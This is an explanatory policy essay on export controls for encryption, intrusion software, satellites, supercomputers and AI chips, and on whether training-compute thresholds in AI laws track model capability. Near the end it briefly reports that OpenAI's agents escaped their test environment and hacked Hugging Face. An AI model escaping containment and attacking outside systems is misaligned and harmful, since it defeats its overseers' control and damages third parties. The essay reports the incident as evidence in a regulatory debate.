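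Several pressures led to this change. Foreign companies were ready to sell encryption that American companies could not export, and open-source programmers could add strong encryption abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had also won two court rulings that the controls violated his right to publish encryption code. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government issued the new rules before the rehearing, and the courts never settled the question.

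Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in freer exports. Their main objection was that encryption strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough for a military secret, and that objection is still hard to answer. Key length measured the relevant capability fairly well, better than training compute measures what an AI model can do. But it couldn't separate legitimate users from dangerous ones, because both needed the same capability. The rules of 2000 were based on the customer instead, which led to new disputes, such as whether a partly state-owned telephone company counted as a government.

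### Intrusion software

Wassenaar members added intrusion software to their list in 2013 to restrict sales of spyware. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed American rules in May 2015, it acknowledged that they would cover penetration-testing tools, which security specialists use to attack a client's systems, with permission, and find weaknesses. The rules would also have covered unpublished research on how to exploit software flaws. A researcher who found a flaw could have needed a licence to explain it to the foreign company that made the software.

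The bureau was not legally required to consult the public on the proposal, but it did, and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the entries covered more than intended, burdened legitimate business and could cripple defensive research. Some supporters of spyware controls shared the concern about research. The campaign group Privacy International warned in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the American text lacked clear protection for researchers.

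The United States abandoned the proposal and spent 2016 and 2017 renegotiating the Wassenaar text. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three main changes. The entries now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes malicious tools more precisely. The control on technical know-how now excludes information shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The new text also excludes products that only deliver basic software updates.

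The new American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. They let companies export the listed tools to most destinations without a licence, but restrict sales to many governments and to private customers in some countries. An exporter also loses this exemption if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

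This last condition comes closest to separating attack from defence. A penetration tester and a spy may run identical code, but the tester has the owner's permission. Officials cannot find that permission by examining the software, so a technical description alone could not have distinguished the two uses.

### Commercial satellites

American commercial satellites have changed lists three times. They were on the Munitions List from 1976 until 1996, when the government moved them to the Commerce list. Congress voted in 1998 to move them back, and they stayed on the Munitions List until 2014.

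The move back to the Munitions List followed two failed launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find out what had gone wrong, and later paid heavy fines. Members of Congress blamed the looser satellite rules, and Congress tightened control of the satellites. But according to Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), the violations mainly concerned information about the rockets, which could have helped China build missiles and which the satellite licences had never covered.

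A foreign satellite with American parts could then require American permission before its maker sold it or launched it from China. In 2002 the French company Alcatel began advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they had no parts covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules for the Munitions List. According to The Space Review, Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. In a later Commerce Department survey, 257 respondents said American export rules had led foreign organisations to avoid American space products or design them out.

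Hoffner doubts that the rules did lasting damage. The American share had largely recovered by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still classed as munitions. The earlier fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several satellite companies. The figures also record revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order, so many satellites counted in 1996–1998 had been ordered under the old munitions rules. Investigators found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite contained American parts whose suppliers had failed to get licences.

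The strict classification clearly gave foreign makers a reason to avoid American parts, and at least one built its marketing around avoiding them. The evidence that this hurt American industry much is weaker, because the survey recorded what American companies believed about their foreign rivals. When satellites returned to the Commerce list in 2014, Congress kept the ban on sales to China, so the buyers who had most wanted ITAR-free satellites still could not use American ones.

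### The case for functional wording

Defining an item by what it does makes the definition less likely to go out of date. The 2017 revision of the intrusion-software controls added exclusions and narrowed the entries but kept the basic definition. A spyware developer can rewrite a program in another language, shrink it or have an AI system write it, and it will still meet the definition if it hides on a device and copies data. Officials raised the encryption limits, by contrast, from 40 bits to 56 and then 64 between 1992 and 2000 before abandoning them. The wording also has to describe a function rather than a method. The geospatial entry named a type of neural network, so a program could do the same job another way and escape control.

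Functional wording is harder to apply to an AI model with thousands of uses. If a general-purpose model can write working spyware, and officials treat the model as software, its developer can still argue that the model was trained for programming in general and not specially designed to generate intrusion software. The release for general-purpose software would support that argument. If another company then trained the model further to produce spyware, 4D004 would be easier to apply, because it covers software "modified" for that purpose. Removing the words "specially designed" would bring the original model under control, along with many ordinary coding assistants.

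## What happened when export controls drew lines by computing performance?

American officials stopped limiting most encryption exports by key length in 2000, but they still limit exports of computers and chips by performance. The performance limits date from the Cold War, when few countries could build a fast computer and one could help an unfriendly government design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines.

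The first export limits on supercomputers named specific machines instead of setting a performance threshold. From 1984 the United States and Japan coordinated sales of about ten listed machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary because the governments did not publish the terms. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

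Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS rating, its "composite theoretical performance", from the design of its hardware. The formula adjusted for the length of the numbers a machine handled, so one scale could cover both desktops and supercomputers. It measured speed rather than total operations. It left out memory and the connections between processors, which often determine how fast a real program runs.

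An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) was already calling fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggesting that officials index them. Instead, presidents raised the threshold seven times between 1993 and 2002. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, describe the sequence:

| Agreed or announced | Threshold (MTOPS) |
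|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| Late 1993 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1995 the figures are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there faced a lower limit, at first 2,000 MTOPS, until officials dropped the distinction in August 2000. *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the final threshold was nearly a thousand times the first. It is one of several reports on these limits by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

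### The wait for Congress

The 1995 policy left companies to judge whether a buyer was civilian. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Officials then had ten days to object, and if they did, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to visit each machine after delivery. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only six months after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

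Six months was a long time in this market. Between July 1999 and August 2000, the administration more than doubled the licensing threshold.

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer on August 31, 1999. TechJunkie gives the 450 MHz model's rating as 2,775 MTOPS. The administration had announced in July that it would raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the waiting period kept the old level in place until January 2000. Apple's head, Steve Jobs, used the restriction to promote the computer, telling customers that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide", according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*.

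He was exaggerating, because under the rules that McLoughlin and Fergusson describe, Apple could sell a machine below 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian in China without a licence if it gave notice and nobody objected. But that procedure suited supercomputers, which sold a few at a time. For a popular desktop, Apple would have had to report every sale in advance and American officials to visit every buyer.

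Sony's PlayStation 2 was also subject to export controls in the spring of 2000, but these were Japanese controls unrelated to the MTOPS threshold. Japan's trade ministry objected first to the console's encryption and then to components that it thought could be adapted for weapons, Hong reported for the games site Gamasutra. By then Sony had sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The ministry soon reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and eased the export procedure.

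### How officials chose the thresholds

Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit on computers makes sense only if some important military tasks require fast computers, some countries of concern are capable of those tasks, and it is possible to control the computers.

The last condition set a lower bound for the threshold. Below a certain speed, computers were so small and numerous, and passed through so many dealers, that no government could track them. The military tasks set an upper bound, since a threshold above the speed they required would exempt some computers that could perform them. In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military tasks required at least about 7,000, and another, which included defence against cruise missiles, at least about 10,000. That left some room for a threshold, but the study expected the lower bound to reach about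 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. It recommended a review at least once a year.

The estimate assumed that a new model stays controllable for two years after it goes on sale. Goodman and colleagues conceded that this was probably too long for workstations, because manufacturers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's sales within those two years.

The administration set the civilian threshold at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the gap. GAO's 1998 report criticised the evidence. The study had treated machines as hard to track once a manufacturer had sold between 200 and several thousand of them, without calculating what tracking would cost. No one had assessed how China or Russia would use the machines. The study's main author told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when their own study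 considered anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the machines were already widely available. In May 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce agency then in charge of the controls, announced that computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available, as the Stanford group had predicted. Four months later, GAO concluded that countries such as China could not readily get such computers from foreign sources without restrictions. Both could be right, because American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and a machine on sale almost everywhere could still be subject to American rules. Japan, Germany and Britain, where the main foreign competitors were based, had similar controls. The bureau's evidence showed that enforcement would be difficult, but not that foreign companies would make any sales that American companies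 lost.

Later thresholds followed the market even more closely. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that officials had chosen 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to sell a 26,000 MTOPS machine widely within months. The president's report to Congress discussed 22 military uses, but a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on computers at or below the new limit.

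The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 rested on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be common. GAO contacted the ten companies the administration had listed as makers of these servers and found that only one, Unisys, was producing them. Some of the others had no plans to. The forecast had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study to check it. Defense officials told GAO they had based the number on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

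### Clusters

A threshold for individual machines does little to stop a buyer from connecting several smaller ones. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Simply adding the ratings of twenty 3,500-MTOPS processors gives 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit officials had just set. GAO reported that engineers had already built clusters of about that speed from ordinary components, and it called the control system ineffective. An Indian facility that the Commerce Department had listed as a weapons risk was advertising its own cluster design.

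However, a cluster can do less than its total speed suggests. Clusters work well when a problem divides into parts that the processors can handle separately. If the processors have to exchange results constantly, they spend much of their time waiting for data. Clusters of that period were also harder to run than to build, because engineers had to do many tasks by hand that a manufacturer's software would have handled.

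Government agencies disagreed about how much clustering mattered. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control effectively. The Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single machine. Each position is plausible for some military tasks, but a limit in MTOPS treats all tasks alike. The Stanford group had suggested that officials start by listing the tasks they wanted to prevent, then consider memory and connections as well as MTOPS.

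By 1998 the group's support for controls had weakened. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) still considered the controls viable but found it increasingly hard to identify military tasks that met all three conditions. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, which he kept only because the 1997 law required them.

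### The 2006 formula

Commerce told GAO in 2002 that it could not replace MTOPS without a change in the law. But after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a new formula in December 2005, the bureau adopted it through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts floating-point operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which scientific programs commonly use. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion such operations per second after an adjustment for the type of processor:

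APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … for every processor in the computer

R is a processor's peak speed. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind.

Suppose a server has 32 ordinary processors, each performing four operations per cycle at 1.6 billion cycles per second. Each processor's peak speed is 6.4 billion operations per second, or 0.0064 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3, the weight for ordinary processors, and then by 32 gives about 0.061 weighted teraflops. With vector processors of the same speed, the result would be about 0.184. The threshold in 2006 was 0.75, so a server would have needed 391 ordinary processors to reach it but only 131 vector processors.

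The weights treated mass-market processors more leniently than the specialised ones in traditional supercomputers, which were easier to control. The formula still left out memory, and the threshold still needed updating. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, and the president again had to report to Congress under the 1997 law. Chip companies still calculate APP. AMD (2026), for example, publishes APP figures for its server processors.

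### The 2022 test for AI chips

In October 2022 the bureau introduced limits on individual chips, mainly to slow China's development of advanced AI. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met two conditions. The first was that its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more. Multiplying by length stopped companies from lowering the result by quoting a chip's speed only for longer numbers, which it processes more slowly. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

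Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 percent above the threshold. Its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The second condition, on connection speed, targeted clusters, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

But the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to avoid only one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with its connections slowed from 900 to 400. Neither change reduced the chip's arithmetic speed for AI, and an H800 still scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

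### The 2023 test and the H20

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect condition and added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The new test had several bands:

| Processing score | Performance density | Rule for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
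| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | At least advance notice to the government |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | At least advance notice to the government |

Density stops a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by selling smaller chips. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but with half the area its density would still be about 6.04, so it would still need a licence.

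Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that score by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.91, below the 3.2 that would have required notice at that score.

| Chip | Score | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
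|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Outside | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Outside | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

The 2023 rule forced a much larger cut in chip performance than the 2022 rule had. A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model is generating text, so the H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in training but a good chip for running models. A test that didn't measure memory became less suitable as developers relied more on giving models time to work through an answer.

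### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, citing the chip's memory and interconnect speeds. In July it reversed itself and promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H800 that the 2023 rule had blocked, and has faster memory.

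A January 2026 rule put this into effect. The bureau now considers applications for China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, only just qualifies. As in 2000, officials seem to have set the limit slightly above a product they meant to allow. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and remains outside the case-by-case policy.

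The licences produced few sales at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Exports were low even though more buyers had received licences, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, and Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to sources cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. China was also restricting purchases. It allowed the first deliveries in August under its own case-by-case import licences, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

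James also reported that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Unlike a limit on each chip's performance, a limit on quantity can restrict clustering, but this one is generous. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

### Renting instead of buying

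Chip limits based on performance also left a gap unrelated to where the thresholds were set. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

The bureau first dealt with foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). Officials disagreed about whether the rules had always required this.

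On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule applies to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. It takes effect in February 2027, after a 90-day delay reported in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Until then, the earlier chip rules and the January licensing policy remain in force. The new rule will still need a performance threshold to identify the chips, but sellers will also have to know whom a data centre serves.

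### The withdrawn control on model weights

The Biden administration briefly extended the control list from chips to the models trained on them. In January 2025, as part of a wider rule on AI exports, the bureau added an entry for the weights, or parameters, of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

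The entry did not cover weights published for anyone to download. It also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, since blocking them would achieve little when a better model was freely available. As published models improved, the exemption would have extended to more powerful unpublished ones. But a developer could also have escaped the control by publishing its weights, which would have made them available to the governments the rule was meant to exclude.

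The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Very few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by then, so the entry's brief existence is little evidence of whether the definition would have worked.

### Did the limits buy time?

A limit that buyers can get around may still be useful. Goodman and colleagues argued in 1995 that controls also succeed when they make an adversary spend more, wait longer or accept more uncertainty. By that standard, a control partly succeeds if it forces a buyer to rely on a cluster that needs a team of engineers to keep it running, even if the cluster is faster than the legal limit.

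Some evidence supports this view for the older computer limits. The Defense Department's 2001 analysis suggests that clusters were an inferior substitute, and the Energy Department thought that faster machines would help China's nuclear designers. But by then the licensing system refused few sales. In 2001, Commerce approved 15 of the 16 applications it received for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS. Approved machines came with conditions on their use, but more than 700 checks in China were still outstanding in January 2002. The government also never measured the delay. GAO found that the Defense Department had not completed the assessments of military effects that Congress required.

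The early chip limits probably achieved little. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had designed the training so that slow connections between chips would not delay the calculations. The limit made this skilled work necessary, but the company could reuse the methods. Chips that Chinese companies bought before October 2023 also kept working after the rule changed.

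The 2023 limit had a stronger effect on each chip, so a buyer of H20s needed far more of them, along with the space and electricity to run them. It is harder to say whether the limit slowed Chinese AI by months or years, because companies could also rent chips abroad and the US government often changed the policy.

The controls delay China, but they also give it an incentive to make its own chips. James argues that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already captured the Chinese market. China wanted its own chip industry anyway, but the controls shielded its chipmakers from American competition while they caught up. If a domestic chip can replace the American one, tightening the American threshold no longer limits what Chinese developers can buy.

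## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

Unlike the export limits on chips, the compute thresholds in the AI Act and the American state laws treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that a model may be dangerous. This works only if developers can count training operations consistently and if models trained with more compute are more capable.

### Counting the operations

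For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, making about six in total. The smaller of the two hypothetical firms could have reached its total by training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

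Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The formula counts only those parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters that used 200 billion of them per token would also take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

AI laws count every operation equally, regardless of the bit length of the numbers involved, whereas the American chip rules multiply a chip's speed by that bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can often train the same model in about half the time, but the operation count under AI laws does not change.

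Outsiders often don't know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on. They can estimate its training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run or, failing that, from the model's test results. Epoch AI has used test results to estimate compute for several models, by fitting a curve to the scores of models with known compute. When it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

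A developer knows its own figures, but the formula covers only a single uninterrupted training run. Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Generating these attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, including for attempts the model never learns from. If the smaller firm's model generated 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on 1 trillion of them, generation would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training 1.2 × 10^24. Applying the formula only to the training tokens would leave out the compute used for generation, which is more than half the total.

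Synthetic data raises the same problem. Generating 2 trillion of the firm's training tokens with a trillion-parameter model would take another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The two additions together would raise the firm's total by 30 percent, to about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Whether a failed run counts toward a model's training compute depends on how the rule defines that term. If a run that needs 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP fails halfway and the firm starts again from scratch, the firm uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to produce a model that reflects only 2.4 × 10^25. The EU lets providers leave out failed experiments that added only to their knowledge. But a firm may restart from a copy saved partway through the failed run, in which case some of that run's work survives in the finished model.

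Developers can also merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. If each original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total could be close to zero, 8 × 10^24 or 1.6 × 10^25, depending on the accounting rule. Only the last figure exceeds the EU threshold. If both models began as copies of the same base model, adding their totals would count the base model's compute twice.

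Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but thought the details mattered little because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. The details make little difference to that trend, but they matter to a company near a threshold. For example, Inflection AI said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the model at 10^25, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model for which the company had reported that amount.

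Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute because the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage. The later stages also added little compute at the time, usually about 1 percent and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew. But they also report that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, counting the later stages too would barely change the total, and neither way of counting would capture how much those improvements add to a model's abilities.

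### The case for a first filter

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) reports that training loss falls predictably as developers increase parameters, data and compute. The relationship is a power law, so in its simplest form each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. For example, if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whether compute rises from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26.

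Heim and Koessler base their argument on this regularity. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and more people come to rely on them. Each of these relationships is less reliable than the one before, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

They prefer compute as a starting point because the better measures are harder to obtain and, unlike compute, are not available before training. Cloud companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning their methods. Compute also costs money, so a threshold spares developers with small budgets. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H200 chip would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $3 an hour, that run would cost about $21 million, and a run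 of 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million.

Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter". A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model. The test results, not the compute total, would generally determine which safeguards were needed.

### Hooker's objection and later evidence

According to Heim and Koessler, the AI researcher Sara Hooker doubts, in a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They reply that Hooker misjudges the limited job a compute threshold should do.

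Using training compute as a first filter handles over-inclusion better than under-inclusion. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, and the EU lets the provider argue for an exemption. But nobody is required to test a dangerous model that the filter misses. The European Commission can still designate such a model for regulation, although California cannot.

Epoch AI has estimated models' training compute from their test results. Among models built with similar methods, scores indicate compute to within a factor of about two. But Epoch AI had to exclude less efficient older models from the curve it used for these estimates, and it declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because newer models need less compute to reach the same score. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two similar models from the same year is more capable,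 but a poor guide to whether a new model is more capable than one from two years earlier, which is the comparison a fixed threshold relies on.

Epoch AI also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scaling laws have a related gap. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still values loss as a research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

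### More ability from less training

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach a given ability with less compute. If the compute required halves every eight months, a tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. An ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would then require 10^25.

| Halving time | Time for the cost to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 4 months | About 13 months |
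| 8 months | About 27 months |
| 12 months | About 40 months |

The current rate is uncertain because the leading developers keep their methods secret. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, guesses that pre-training methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. If that was one year's progress, the compute needed for the same result halved in about seven and a half months and would fall tenfold in about 25 months.

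If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model trained with just below 10^26 FLOP two years from now would match one trained with 8 × 10^26 today. That is more compute than the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models, while growing training runs bring more models of ordinary capability above it.

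Distillation is a faster way to get a capable model with less compute, though someone must first train the larger model. Suppose the smaller firm's 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens, and the firm uses them to train a new model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training takes 6 × 10^23. Even if the firm counts the compute used to generate the tokens, the new model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the larger model's.

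The Center for Data Innovation mentions other ways to derive a cheaper model from an existing one. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, pruning deletes parameters that contribute little, and sparse upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. Small models can also be advanced. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

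### Computing spent on answers

A model also uses compute each time it answers, at about two operations per parameter per token. For the smaller firm's model, a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much. The user may get a much better answer, but the model's training compute stays the same. A customer could also run the model many times on one problem and keep the best result.

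Training the firm's model took as much compute as producing 1.2 billion of the long answers. A popular service can produce that many, and its users get abilities that a regulator looking only at training compute would not expect.

Spending by large developers suggests that a single training run uses little of their computing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to the Epoch AI analysis *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At $3 an hour for an H200, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 2 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for things such as serving customers, running experiments and training other models.

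### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train its Claude models. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

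If Anthropic counts compute the way California does, most of its 2026 models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if one of its models passed 10^26 operations. But California requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release the others without one.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is still unclear how Anthropic treated synthetic data, failed runs and models distilled from larger ones. Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded 10^26.

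Nesov, a well-informed outsider, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26, so his guess for those models was apparently too high by a factor of at least three. Regulators cannot rely on such guesses to determine who is above a threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can verify compute, but this helps only if the law gives someone access to the records.

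Nesov guesses that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If so, and if the newer methods are three times as effective, a developer could now match it with about 10^26 FLOP, right at California's threshold. Both the compute figure and the threefold gain are guesses, but they illustrate how quickly developers could match a model that was clearly above the threshold with one that barely reaches it.

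McCandlish also argued that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left a serious incident outside the law. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That could mean the model had used too little compute, but SB 53 also limits which kinds of incident developers must report. The case supports lowering the compute threshold only if compute was the reason the incident fell outside the law.

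### Whether to lower the line to 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it believes it trains more efficiently. If rivals use more compute to train similar models, those models may already exceed 10^26 FLOP, while the lower threshold would cover many of Anthropic's for the first time. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures.

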